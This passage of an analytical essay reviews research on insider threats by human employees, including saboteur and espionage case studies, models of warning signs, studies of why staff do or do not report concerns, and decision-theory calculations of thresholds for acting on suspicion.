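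### Common signs and telling signs

The behaviour that people noticed in the saboteurs was often ordinary. Keeney and colleagues list lateness, truancy, arguments with co-workers and poor performance. More specific signs were much rarer. The insider's planning was noticeable in 37 percent of cases. In 31 percent, somebody else knew something about the insider's plans or activities, and about two times in three that person was a co-worker. Only 20 percent of the saboteurs made a direct threat, nearly always to a third party instead of the target, so an organisation that waits for a threat will miss the other 80 percent. But investigating everybody who argues and turns up late would mean investigating a good part of the staff.

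Organisations missed some of the stronger signs. Moore and colleagues found that 87 percent of the 30 saboteurs they studied had taken technical steps that the organisation did not detect, such as setting up secret accounts or downloading hacking tools. The night-time copying at the invented payroll company was this kind of sign.

In the larger set of cases, the insider faced consequences in 74 percent of the cases where someone had noticed worrying behaviour. This is evidence against Moore and colleagues' further claim that organisations ignored the behaviour they could see. Many employers had therefore acted but had not stopped the attack. Often the employer's own action was the trigger, since 59 percent of the saboteurs had left the organisation by the time they struck. In 26 percent of all cases, the employer had never shut off the leaver's access. An employer can close an account on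 someone's last day without predicting what that person might do next.

The definition of sabotage shaped the findings on motive. Revenge played a part in 84 percent of the incidents, but Keeney and colleagues had left out attacks whose main purpose was money or stolen information, and covered those in separate reports. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in *Insider Threats*, a blog post from the month the study appeared, that if you study mainly destructive acts, the main motive will of course be revenge. He also noted that the study did not cover how common such attacks are.

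### Larger collections

The first edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, in 2005, drew on 150 cases. For the 2021 edition, Gardner and colleagues drew on more than 3,000, including fraud, theft and espionage as well as sabotage. But the added cases have not produced a firmer figure for how often warning signs came first. The stressor Gardner and colleagues record most often is losing a job, in 375 incidents, followed by resigning, in 245. The most frequent concerning behaviour, in 89 incidents, is going to work for a competitor, which is legal and very common.

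Disgruntlement appears in only 57 incidents in the whole collection, whereas other people had seen 57 percent of the original 49 saboteurs as disgruntled. Disgruntlement among insiders has presumably not fallen that much. Fraudsters and thieves may have less of a grudge than saboteurs, and there is little reason for court papers about an embezzler to mention his mood. A blank in such a database may mean that the sign was absent or only that nobody recorded it, and the totals do not distinguish between the two.

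For spies, the longest series comes from PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) used open sources to identify 117 people, most of whom had been charged with espionage or attempted espionage. The count rose to 150 cases in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), 173 people in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) and 209 in *Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947-2015* (Herbig, 2017). That is a tiny number compared with the millions of Americans who have held clearances, but it is not the full total. According to History News Network, the 2002 report acknowledged that government files hold further cases that remain classified.

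In hindsight, spies' lives can seem full of warning signs. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, of whom 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Nine of the 24 drank more while they were spying. Some of that drinking may have resulted from the espionage, in which case it could have helped to catch them but came too late to warn anyone before the spying began.

Britain has its own collection, built by CPNI, NPSA's predecessor. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* sorts most of the computer cases into five types: helping outsiders to break in; taking sensitive information out; looking up records illegally or corrupting a process; sabotage; and fraud. These types describe what insiders did with their access and don't cover how they had behaved beforehand.

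### The critical pathway

Shaw and Sellers tried to find a common sequence of events in cases like these. Their critical pathway starts with predispositions, the vulnerabilities that people bring to a job. These include psychiatric conditions that affect judgement, difficult personalities, earlier rule-breaking, and ties to criminals or rival organisations. For example, in 1955 police arrested John Walker, who later became a spy, for burgling a petrol station, and a judge let him choose between jail and the military.

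Stressors, which may be personal, professional or financial, then aggravate these vulnerabilities. Even a welcome change can be a stressor if it takes effort to adjust to. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee, did most of his spying during the three years when his wife was dying of cancer, not long after his mother's sudden death.

Concerning behaviours follow, giving other people their first real chance to notice trouble. Jonathan Pollard, who spied for Israel, threatened to sue his supervisor and told dramatic lies about kidnapping and torture. The last element Shaw and Sellers list before the hostile act is a poor response by the organisation. It may overlook the behaviour, investigate it badly or dismiss the person so abruptly that the danger grows. After Chelsea Manning had a violent outburst and was demoted, the Army took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified material.

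Shaw and Sellers say that risk rises as these factors accumulate, that the factors tend to appear in roughly this order, and that very few employees ever show all of them. They also say good management can take someone off the path. They built the model from individual espionage cases and earlier studies, including Keeney and colleagues' study of saboteurs. Their evidence for the order comes from the same unpublished manuscript as the 78 percent figure, and elsewhere in the article they list the order as something researchers could still test. They acknowledge that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

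The model is easy to fit to past attackers, so readers should be less impressed when it fits. Shaw and Sellers apply it to Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in 1780, and find that he had been a show-off and a daredevil with money troubles. Arnold's story does match, but so would the stories of many officers who stayed loyal. The organisational stage is especially easy to fit, because whatever managers did failed to prevent the attack, and an investigator can always record that as a poor response. The investigator can call them inattentive if they did nothing, or say they provoked the attacker if they fired him.

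Loose definitions make it even easier to fit cases to the model. Using an earlier version of the same ideas, Moore and colleagues found predispositions in all 30 of their saboteurs, but their examples range from arrests and drug addiction to panic attacks and poor personal hygiene. Shaw and Sellers describe Ana Montes, an intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, as showing concerning behaviour because she reportedly left an urgent Pentagon meeting and alienated colleagues. The model's developers have since used her as an example of an insider who escapes notice. Both descriptions may be fair, but a scoring method needs to use just one of them.

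### A model with several routes

Multiple Approach Pathways to Insider Threat (MAP-IT) is a rival model whose developers disagree with Shaw and Sellers's claim that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". MAP-IT's developers think most insider harm grows out of ordinary social life, and they divide it into three routes.

On the unintentional route, expected to be the most common, people want to belong and to follow the rules but take shortcuts, such as not changing a password. On the ambivalent route, people have divided loyalties. Reality Winner, a contractor who leaked a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, had complained formally that her workplace televisions always showed Fox News, and had failed to get the fieldwork abroad that she wanted. On the intentional route, people set out to harm the organisation, help themselves or serve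 an outside cause. People can move from one route to another as their circumstances change. An employee who feels betrayed by the organisation may at first be torn, then resolve the conflict by deciding that the organisation deserves what he is about to do.

A manager using the critical pathway would look for a troubled individual. One using MAP-IT would also look for problems in the workplace, such as a team where people treat each other badly or an agency whose staff have come to doubt its purpose. MAP-IT also explains why a committed spy may look normal, since he feels no conflict and has good reason to be pleasant. MAP-IT's developers cite PERSEREC's cases, in which divided loyalties were a strong motive for 35 percent of the spies since 1990.

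The gap between the models has narrowed, because the critical pathway's developers now accept that people reach a hostile act by many different paths and that some of them were never disgruntled. MAP-IT is the more believable account of Winner, who showed few signs of disorder, but it has been tested less. Its developers describe the links between personality, workplace and route as hypothetical, and say case studies cannot settle which route a person took. A manager could use either model to think of questions to ask about an employee, but neither gives good grounds for turning the answers into a numerical score.

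### The missing comparison group

All these collections leave out harmless staff, so they supply only half of a sign's likelihood ratio. The missing half can matter more than the published one. Suppose a group of companies employs 100,000 people, 100 of whom will one day commit sabotage, and 97 of those 100 show a particular sign. The table gives the result for four rates of that sign among the 99,900 harmless staff.

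| Harmless staff who show the sign | Harmless people with the sign | Saboteurs with the sign | Chance that a person with the sign is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 79,920 | 97 | 1 in 825 |
| 50 percent | 49,950 | 97 | 1 in 516 |
| 10 percent | 9,990 | 97 | 1 in 104 |
| 1 percent | 999 | 97 | 1 in 11 |

The table assumes that 1 in 1,000 employees is a saboteur and that 97 percent of saboteurs show the sign. In the top row, an employee who shows the sign is hardly more likely to be a saboteur than the average employee. In the bottom row, the sign is well worth a conversation, though ten of every eleven people who show it are harmless. The base rate is invented, and a lower one would reduce the chance in every row that someone who shows the sign is a saboteur.

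Signs such as lateness, arguments and a spell of poor work surely belong near the top of the table if an investigator can search several years of someone's career. Some better-defined signs may too. In surveys by security companies, 45 percent of employees (Tessian) and 63 percent (Code42) admitted taking data from an old employer to a new one. About one American in ten has a personality disorder, which the critical pathway counts as a predisposition. A threat to wreck the billing system probably belongs in the bottom row, but nobody has measured that either.

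The study closest to a proper comparison is a pilot by the critical pathway's developers, who scored three groups with an index based on the model. People with clean records averaged 14.8 points, people referred for investigation 27.0, and known offenders from the archives 51.7. This is the order the model predicts, and a collection of attackers alone could not have shown it. In a second pilot, the developers scored the same people several times and found that their scores rose as the act approached.

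These results are encouraging but don't yet justify acting on a score. Investigators have uncovered an archived offender's debts, drinking and quarrels, so he would probably score higher than an uninvestigated colleague who had behaved the same way. People in the middle group may have been referred because of the behaviour that the index counts. Averages also hide the overlap between groups. If a few percent of harmless staff score above 50, in a large workforce they will far outnumber the offenders who do. The developers call the results preliminary, and they earn money by training people to use the model. They also say that anger, blame and a sense of victimhood were more frequent among people who went on to commit insider acts than among employees who were merely unhappy. That is the right comparison, because a manager who already knows that an employee is unhappy wants to know whether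 he is dangerous.

### Attacks that never reach a collection

The figures for attackers cover only those who were caught. Keeney and colleagues note that organisations often don't report insider attacks to the police because the damage is too small, the evidence is too weak or they want to avoid publicity. Insiders who were never suspected probably showed fewer warning signs than those in the files, since someone who has shouted at his boss is likely to be suspected first when a server fails. The collections therefore probably overstate how often attackers give warning.

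The number of warning signs people see also depends on how closely they look. Moore and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which managers who trust their staff let monitoring lapse, see fewer warning signs as a result, and take this as proof that their trust was justified. An organisation where monitoring had largely lapsed would have few warnings on file when an attack came, and could easily record the attack as one without warning signs.

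Averted attacks, by contrast, make warning signs look less useful than they are. If the payroll administrator had meant to sell the files and his manager had talked him out of it, a researcher who later used the company's staff as a harmless comparison group would include him and count his warning signs as false alarms.

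## Surveys, interviews and an experiment on whether staff report

Case files can show that colleagues noticed something before an attack, but not how often people who notice something report it. Researchers have tried to find this out by counting reports, asking staff what they would do and, in one experiment, sending employees a suspicious approach to see who would tell the security office.

Americans with security clearances are a useful group to study because the rules oblige them to report concerns about one another. *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), written for PERSEREC, collected what was known about them. It cites a study of 864 cases from 1998 in which people lost their clearances. Supervisors supplied 13 percent of the damaging information about military staff and 4 or 5 percent of that about civilians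 and contractors. Co-workers supplied about 1 percent at most.

Another team sampled 4,721 files on routine re-checks of clearance holders, in which investigators interview people who know the holder. Supervisors gave relevant information in 2 to 5 percent of the cases where investigators interviewed them, depending on the agency, compared with 1 to 3 percent for co-workers and 16 to 29 percent for former spouses, though investigators seldom interviewed former spouses.

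Wood and Marshall-Mies conclude that staff probably underreport. The number of reports alone doesn't prove this, since most clearance holders may give their colleagues nothing to report, and a former spouse sees debts and drinking that colleagues never see. To calculate a reporting rate, researchers also need to know how many people saw something to report.

An anonymous survey of federal employees in 1992, which Wood and Marshall-Mies also describe, did cover that. It found that 18 percent had seen fraud, waste or abuse in the previous year, and half of those had reported it. The reporting rate rose with the seriousness of the act, from 35 percent for using an official position for personal gain to 53 percent for theft of federal funds and 78 percent for bribes, though the figure for bribes is based on just 23 people. Reporting rates for warning signs are probably lower, because these employees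 had seen actual misconduct, whereas someone who sees a warning sign has to guess what might follow.

### What staff say they would report

To find out why staff made so few reports, Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies. They also ran six focus groups, with 20 supervisors and 19 co-workers, at two military bases and an intelligence agency. Security contacts at each site invited the participants, so the groups presumably included few people who distrusted the security office.

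The participants accepted the duty to report and said they would readily report a security violation, unexplained wealth or a colleague who pulled a knife. They were much less willing to report drinking, marital trouble or emotional problems. One supervisor guessed that with such problems, "for every case that is reported, 100 are not". A co-worker described a man who reeked of alcohol in the lift. His managers had disciplined him, but everyone knew he was still drinking.

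The rules did little to help them decide. The Defense Department told co-workers to report information of "potentially serious security significance" and listed thirteen areas of concern, from foreign influence to sexual behaviour. Supervisors wanted to know which reports were compulsory and which were up to them. One suggested sorting behaviour into red, yellow and green.

Their confidence about clear breaches may be too high, because a breach can look innocent when a colleague commits it. Co-workers of Jerry Whitworth, who spied for the Soviet Union with John Walker, saw him copy a sensitive communications line without permission, saw classified papers in his locker and knew that he took such papers home. They assumed he was keeping up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. A co-worker did report Jonathan Pollard for carrying a package of Top Secret papers out of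 the building late on a Friday, and the report led to his arrest. Pollard's supervisor already wanted to get rid of him for lying and late work, but had not suspected a security problem.

PERSEREC (2019) returned to the subject with a literature review and expert interviews, this time focusing on why supervisors fail to recognise or report signs. The experts' advice had changed little in sixteen years. They recommended clearer policy, more training with realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted the department to hold people accountable for failing to report. That would probably produce more reports, but supervisors who feared punishment might report every trivial oddity to protect themselves. PERSEREC also looked at a set of British assessment tools, which it judged unsuitable for use on everyone with a clearance but an excellent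 model for assessing people in high-risk posts.

Researchers from Carleton University in Canada heard similar answers from bank staff. *The pull to do nothing would be strong* (Holden, Munro and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews from 16 financial services organisations and found that employees want to report worrying behaviour by a colleague, "but not at their own expense". Some participants said both that they would report and that they would not. This is a reason to be wary of surveys, because a questionnaire records only one of those answers, and nobody can tell whether the person would act on it.

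The largest such survey comes from Red Goat, a security company with a commercial interest in the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it asked 1,145 people in various countries and industries how likely they would be to report a friend, a colleague, a new employee, a senior employee or a contractor in five situations. The milder ones included noticing that someone had become withdrawn or had criticised the company on social media. In the most serious, where the person kept strange hours and brought unauthorised people into the building, 97 percent said they would report a contractor and 96 percent a new employee, but only 14 percent a senior employee. Respondents were reluctant to report friends and colleagues however serious the behaviour was.

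A partner at Red Goat concluded that the people with the most authority "will not be reported if they abuse their position". That claim is stronger than the survey can support, because the survey measured what people said they would do in imagined situations. Some of the gap may reflect good judgement, since a director may have reason to work late and the authority to let visitors in, but that alone can't easily explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points for the same behaviour. Co-workers in PERSEREC's focus groups also believed that senior people escaped discipline, and asked why anyone should bother to report them.

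### MITRE's experiment

In 2020, behavioural psychologists at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, tested what employees actually do. MITRE's *Economic Espionage* describes how they sent LinkedIn messages to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company in the Washington area. The sender appeared to be a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. The three messages were based on ones that foreign adversaries had used, and each went clearly further than the last.

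The researchers then invited people to a one-hour security interview, whether or not they had reported the messages. They asked open questions and gave each person a 109-item questionnaire about attitudes, intentions, decisions, perceptions and emotions. MITRE put the reporting rate at no more than 39 percent. A later article, *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* (Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, 2024), gave it as 35 percent and called the approach unambiguous.

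Both rates are far below the 96 and 97 percent of Red Goat's respondents who said they would report a newcomer or a contractor. The survey and the experiment aren't directly comparable, because the experiment measured whether people reported an approach made to them, not a colleague's behaviour. The approach came from an unknown recruiter, so loyalty to a colleague can't explain why more than 180 of the 300 employees kept quiet. Loyalty might make people even less willing to report a colleague, but they may also have months to notice a colleague's odd behaviour, while a LinkedIn message is easy to ignore. The rate at which staff report colleagues could therefore be higher or lower than 39 percent.

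The interviews could have shown which reasons for silence matter most. MITRE says that reporters and non-reporters differed statistically in their attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but it doesn't describe the differences in its summary. According to MITRE's *Media & Publications*, the team keeps most of its work private to protect its sponsors and avoid helping adversaries. The interviews also had a weakness, because an employee explaining to security why he had not reported a foreign recruiter had good reason to choose an innocent-sounding excuse.

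In March 2022 a foreign programme for recruiting researchers emailed 57 MITRE employees in a real recruitment attempt, and three reported it, according to MITRE (2023). Others said they had deleted the email, ignored it or never seen it. Some of these answers may be excuses too, but most people delete unwanted emails every day without deciding to hide anything. Deleting the email protected the employee but did not alert the security office to the recruitment attempt.

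### Six reasons for silence

The reasons people give for not reporting call for different remedies, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

**Uncertainty about what a sign means** came up throughout PERSEREC's focus groups. People could not see what a colleague's drinking had to do with espionage. They asked for named examples, preferably about ordinary employees instead of famous spies. Wood and Marshall-Mies proposed a short list of serious behaviours that staff must report. Examples should help with cases like Whitworth's, where colleagues saw a breach and explained it away. They are less useful for drinking, because staff may be right to doubt the link. Theodore Sarbin, a psychologist who reviewed the research for PERSEREC, argued that such personal failings do little to predict whether someone will become a spy. If he was right, teaching staff to see a strong link would mislead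 them.

Colleagues who don't know what to make of someone may also turn him into a joke. In CREST's *In Pursuit of Insider Risk*, a podcast from a British security research centre, the psychologist Rosalind Searle describes a man at a technical organisation who didn't fit in and made his colleagues uneasy. They nicknamed him "007", which gave him a place in the group. He later became a serious insider threat, and Searle thinks the nickname inadvertently encouraged him. She reconstructed the case afterwards, so the joke may look more important than it was.

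Loyalty is harder to change with better instructions. Sarbin argued that people learn from childhood to despise informers, and that appeals to national security won't overcome this. Robert Giacalone, who wrote a second review for PERSEREC, expected clearer rules and training to raise reporting slightly. The federal surveys give some reason to think Sarbin was too pessimistic, since the share of witnesses to fraud, waste or abuse who reported it rose from 30 percent in 1983 to 50 percent in 1992. A law protecting whistleblowers passed in 1989, but nobody has shown that it caused the rise.

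When loyalty keeps staff from reporting a colleague, the remedy that fits best is to make reporting a way of helping that colleague. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said from prison that he wished someone had told his supervisor he had a problem he wasn't handling well. He thought it would have stopped him, at least for a while. A prisoner's account of what might have saved him is weak evidence. Staff will also accept this argument only if reports do lead to help. Managers at a third of the agencies in PERSEREC's study wanted to move towards this approach and offer a chance of treatment before anyone lost a job.

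**Fear of retaliation** has some basis. In the 1992 survey, two-fifths of the employees who reported misconduct said they had suffered or been threatened with retaliation. One co-worker told the focus group that "somehow people find out that you have reported and it comes back on you". Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that if a person who reports asks for confidentiality, only security managers should know their name. But in a team of five, the details of a report may reveal who made it.

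A confidential adviser may help more. This is someone outside the chain of command with whom an employee can discuss a worry before deciding whether to report it. An adviser might appeal because some co-workers in the focus groups would speak only to a supervisor they trusted, and others only to somebody they knew in security. Searle says in the CREST podcast that informal reporting routes did more than formal codes of conduct to keep people doing the right thing. Her research covered misconduct in organisations generally, so it only indirectly supports using an adviser to deal with insider threats.

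Confidentiality protects only the person who reports, so it doesn't ease the **fear of ruining someone**. Supervisors told Wood and Marshall-Mies that they lost all control of a case once it went to security. One joked, "With Security, it's the death penalty!" They preferred human resources because it had a range of penalties, while security could only grant or refuse a clearance, and an employee without one could not work. Jack Teixeira's supervisors withheld what they knew partly because of the same fear. A graded response is the obvious remedy, provided staff know about it before they have anything to report. Some supervisors liked security's severity when they wanted to remove someone. After an employee pulled a knife in the car park, taking away his clearance was easy, but dismissing him through human resources was slow and difficult.

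There is least evidence for the **belief that others will report**. Caputo and colleagues use a model from psychological research on how bystanders leave an emergency to one another. In the model, a person has to notice an event, see it as a risk, take responsibility for reporting it, decide how to do so and then act. PERSEREC's participants didn't give this belief as one of their main reasons for not reporting, but people may not recognise it in themselves. The case of the man in the lift, whose drinking everyone knew about, is consistent with it. An organisation can make a particular person responsible for reporting, such as each employee's supervisor, and tell everyone else that a second report about the same event is welcome. This works only if the supervisor is around to notice, and some supervisors in the focus groups said they hardly ever saw their staff.

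The last reason is the **belief that nothing will follow**. One supervisor was worried about a woman who held a clearance, and worked up the courage to tell an investigator during an interview. Officials dismissed her concern, and soon afterwards the woman had a complete breakdown. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before doing anything like that again. Feedback is the natural remedy. Co-workers said that even an email confirming that security had looked at the information would help, and Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended acknowledging every report and, where appropriate, telling the reporter the outcome. An acknowledgement takes little effort, but the outcome may be private to the person concerned, and revealing it could warn a suspect. Feedback also can't make up for a security office that really does ignore reports.

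The focus groups expressed both a fear that a report would ruin someone and a belief that the office would do nothing with it. Both views can persist where staff do not know what happens to reports. The office could publish yearly totals of how many reports led to no action, an offer of help, or a lost clearance. If the organisation was large enough to prevent individuals from being identified, these totals would correct whichever belief was wrong without revealing anything about a particular case.

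### A trial of training

Of these remedies, only training appears to have been tested in a randomised experiment. This fits Paul Martin's complaint in the CREST podcast that much of the field rests on custom and supposition. Martin is a former head of the British agency that is now NPSA. Davison (2024), in *In-Depth Research Report Examines the Barriers for Insider Threat Reporting*, also lists training among the Carleton team's recommendations, along with consistent policies, well-publicised reporting programmes and incentives for staff who report, but interviews could not test whether these remedies work.

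Caputo and colleagues recruited 72 MITRE employees and randomly split them into two groups of 36. Both groups read slides about strangers who use friendly conversation to extract sensitive information. One group then practised for about five weeks, receiving a mixture of suspicious and harmless messages and feedback on which ones they should have reported. The researchers told both groups that the study was over, but kept sending test messages for a year.

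The practised group reported 54.7 percent of the suspicious messages, compared with 31.0 percent for the group that had only read the slides. In the final test, after a year, the rates were 42.9 and 17.6 percent, so the gain lasted. But the trial was small, the participants were volunteers, and the practised group had spent more time thinking about such messages. In both groups, employees who had been at MITRE longer tended to report fewer suspicious messages.

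The practised group also raised more false alarms, reporting 20.0 percent of the harmless networking messages compared with 8.3 percent for the other group. The practised group was therefore 2.7 times as likely to report a suspicious message as a harmless one, while the other group was 3.7 times as likely. Caputo and colleagues calculate that practice made people somewhat better at telling the messages apart. But the raw rates suggest that it mainly lowered their threshold for reporting, so they caught more of the suspicious messages, but a report from them was weaker evidence that a message was suspicious.

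Caputo and colleagues describe a false alarm as the less serious error in reporting. That is reasonable for an email from a stranger, which an analyst can check and close without harming anyone. However, the trial sent only five harmless test messages in a year. A busy employee may receive hundreds of real ones, and reporting a fifth of them would soon overwhelm a small security office. If similar training made staff more willing to report one another, the false alarms would be about colleagues, and the harm would depend on how the organisation responded.

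## Calculating where a threshold should lie

After five weeks of practice, MITRE's volunteers caught more of the suspicious messages but also raised more false alarms. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much worse a missed approach is than a false alarm. Organisations face the same trade-off whenever they consider a step against an insider. Decision theory gives a short formula for the action threshold, but most of the numbers that go into it are guesses.

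### The rule for one step

Take one step, such as a conversation, and one employee. The formula needs three quantities:

- p is the probability, given everything the organisation knows, that the employee will cause serious harm if it does nothing.
- B is the benefit of taking the step with a harmful employee, compared with doing nothing.
- C is the cost of taking the step with a harmless employee.

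B and C have to be in the same units, and they can include damage to a person's career as well as money. The step is worth taking when its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C. Dividing by B + C then gives the action threshold:

p > C / (B + C)

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If B is 99 times C, the threshold is 1 percent, and it can be right to act on 100 people even if 98 of them are harmless.

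B is usually much smaller than the damage an insider could do, because a step doesn't always work. If the damage is L and the step prevents it with probability e, then B is roughly e × L. Suppose a needless conversation with a harmless employee does 1 unit of damage, suspending a harmless employee does 20, and a theft of customers' bank details does 1,000. If a conversation stops one thief in five, its B is 200. Suspension might stop two in five, because some thieves will already have copied what they wanted, and its B is then 400. The threshold is therefore 1/201, or about 0.5 percent, for a conversation and 20/420, or about 4.8 percent, for suspension.

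A conversation has a low threshold only if it works reasonably well. If it stopped one thief in 50, its B would be 20 and its threshold would also be 4.8 percent. It could also do harm by prompting a thief to hurry or destroy evidence, which is why the FBI tells employers not to alert a suspected spy. If it does such harm, B is negative and the conversation is a mistake however likely the employee is to be a thief.

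### Ten thousand employees

Suppose the invented payroll company has 10,000 staff, and 5 of them will do serious harm unless someone stops them. Its monitors detect bulk copying of files at night. Of the harmful staff, 80 percent do this at some point, and 2 percent of the rest also do it, to run backups or meet deadlines. The monitors therefore detect 4 harmful people and about 200 harmless ones. Night copying is 40 times as common among harmful staff, but someone who does it has only about a 2 percent chance of being harmful.

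Two percent is above the threshold for a conversation but below the threshold for suspension, so the company should talk to all 204 people and suspend none of them on this evidence.

Suppose some of the 204 have also asked for access that their jobs don't require. Half of harmful staff do this, compared with 5 percent of harmless staff, so the request has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two signs are independent, 2 of the 4 harmful people and 10 of the 200 harmless ones will show both. The chance that any one of these 12 people is harmful is 2 in 12, or about 17 percent.

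| Group | People | Harmful | Net gain from talking to all of them | Net gain from suspending all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied files at night | 204 | 4 | 600 | −2,400 |
| Copied files at night and asked for access | 12 | 2 | 390 | 600 |

Such sums are quickest with odds, the number of harmful people for each harmless one. Before any sign, the odds that an employee is harmful are about 1 to 2,000. Each independent sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. Night copying brings them to 1 to 50, and the access request then brings them to 1 to 5, which means one in six employees who show both signs is harmful.

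The 4.8 percent threshold comes from comparing suspension with doing nothing, but the company could also talk to the employee. Suspension gains 200 units more than a conversation if the employee is harmful and loses 19 units more if he is harmless, so it is the better choice only when the probability that he is harmful is above 19/219, or about 8.7 percent. Between 4.8 and 8.7 percent, suspending him is better than ignoring him but worse than talking to him. A company using a graded response should compare each step with the next milder one available.

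Ten of the 12 people the company suspends will be harmless. If the company thought that suspending a harmless employee was 100 times as bad as a needless conversation, the threshold would rise to at least 20 percent and it would suspend nobody. Nobody has a figure for how harmful a wrongful suspension is.

### Why reports should start lower

Suppose three people at the company each see one weak sign in the same employee. His manager sees him in an angry quarrel, a colleague hears him ask to borrow a login, and someone in another department notices his unusual interest in its files. Each sign has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the three are independent.

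Any one of these signs raises the odds from 1 to 2,000 to 1 to 400, a probability of about 0.25 percent. That is half the probability required for a conversation, so if each witness applied the company's action threshold, none would report anything. But if one person receives all three reports, the combined likelihood ratio is 5 × 5 × 5, or 125, and the probability is about 5.9 percent. Two reports would give 1.2 percent, which is still enough for a conversation. The witnesses can't make this calculation themselves, just as the officers who heard Hasan's lectures could not weigh his messages to Aulaqi. The reporting threshold therefore has to be lower than the lowest action threshold.

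Handling reports always imposes some burden, because someone has to read them. Suppose that half of harmful staff and 10 percent of harmless staff show each of these signs. If witnesses report every instance, the company will receive about 3,000 reports, nearly all about harmless people. About 282 employees will show at least two of the signs, and 2 or 3 of them will be harmful. Talking to all 282 would gain about 220 units, where one unit is the burden of a needless conversation. The system is therefore worth running only if handling a report imposes less than about a fourteenth of that burden. A report could plausibly meet this limit if a clerk files it and a computer matches it by name, but not if it triggers an interview.

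### One test, two cut-offs

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies similar arithmetic to polygraph tests for staff at American nuclear weapons laboratories. The committee imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), which the committee thought was better than a real polygraph could achieve.

With a sensitive cut-off, 1,606 people fail the test, and 8 of them are spies. A strict cut-off reduces the number who fail to 41, but only 2 of them are spies, and the other 8 spies pass. The strict cut-off classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be correct for 99.9 percent.

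The chance that someone who fails the test is a spy is about 0.5 percent with the sensitive cut-off and 4.9 percent with the strict one. By coincidence, these are almost the same as the payroll company's thresholds for a conversation and for suspension. Under the company's invented values, the expected benefits and harms of talking to all 1,606 people who fail at the sensitive cut-off would roughly balance, as would those of suspending the 41 who fail at the strict one. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the laboratory would need a better test or further evidence to reduce both.

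The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening employees. If laboratories used it anyway, a failed test should lead only to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee. Doctors treat a positive screening result in much the same way, but they often have a more accurate follow-up test. The council found no such test for spies, so many of the 1,598 loyal employees who fail the test may remain under suspicion even after an investigation.

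### When the assumptions fail

The 17 percent figure is correct only if the two signs are independent within each group. Harmless staff who copy files at night must be no more likely than other harmless staff to ask for extra access, and the same must hold among harmful staff. A server move would break this assumption because it gives harmless staff a reason to do both. If 30 percent of the 200 harmless night copiers had asked for access, instead of 5 percent, 62 people would show both signs and 2 of them would be harmful. The probability would be 3.2 percent, too low for suspension. Before combining signs, an analyst should therefore ask whether one innocent fact could explain them all. Three reports of the same quarrel should also be counted as one sign.

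The base rate is harder to check. The table keeps the signs the same and varies only the number of harmful staff.

| Harmful staff in 10,000 | Probability after night copying | Probability after night copying and an access request | Best response to night copying alone | Best response to both signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 percent | 3.8 percent | None | Conversation |
| 5 | 2.0 percent | 17 percent | Conversation | Suspension |
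| 20 | 7.4 percent | 44 percent | Conversation | Suspension |

The probabilities vary widely, but the best response changes less. Talking to someone who has copied files at night is worthwhile if more than about 1 employee in 8,000 is harmful. A manager who can't say whether the rate is 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 500 can still be fairly sure that a conversation is right. Suspending someone who shows both signs is worthwhile only if at least about 1 employee in 4,200 is harmful, so the case for it is weaker.

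Waiting for more evidence also gives harmful people time to act. Suppose that one of the two harmful people who will show both signs steals the files before he asks for access. The gain from suspending the 12 people then falls from 600 units to 200. That is still far better than suspending all 204 at once, which loses 2,400. The conversations can go ahead without waiting, and so can a mild, reversible step such as switching off bulk downloads for a week. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for computer alarms as a middle course between responding to every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the system useless.

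Organisations often delay acting on warning signs without having chosen to. Moore, Mundie and Collins (2013), in *A System Dynamics Model for Investigating Early Detection of Insider Threat Risk*, distinguish the risk that an insider's behaviour would reveal to someone who saw all of it from the risk that the organisation has observed. The observed risk crosses the alert threshold later, because some departments don't record what they see or are slow to pass it on. Moore and colleagues believe that faster reporting of a wider range of signs could cut detection times by a third to a half, though this was a hypothesis for their model to explore, not a result from a working programme. This kind of delay gains the organisation nothing, whereas a deliberate wait may produce better evidence.

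Insiders can also learn which signs the organisation looks for. Robert Hanssen searched the FBI's database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him, and according to Bunn and Sagan he avoided jobs that would have required a polygraph. They also describe a Russian nuclear institute where every insider knew to plan a theft for a Thursday, because the institute turned off its more sensitive radiation detector that day, when work next door set it off.

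If harmful staff at the payroll company learned about the monitors and only 20 percent of them still copied files at night, the sign's likelihood ratio would fall from 40 to 10. Only about one in 201 employees who showed the sign would be harmful, and a conversation would barely break even. The insiders who adapt may also be the most dangerous. The National Research Council worried most about major security threats using polygraph countermeasures, since they have strong reasons to learn them and the resources to do so. Signs that are part of the harmful act are harder to avoid, since a thief can stop complaining about his boss but still has to copy the files.

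### How false alarms wear people down

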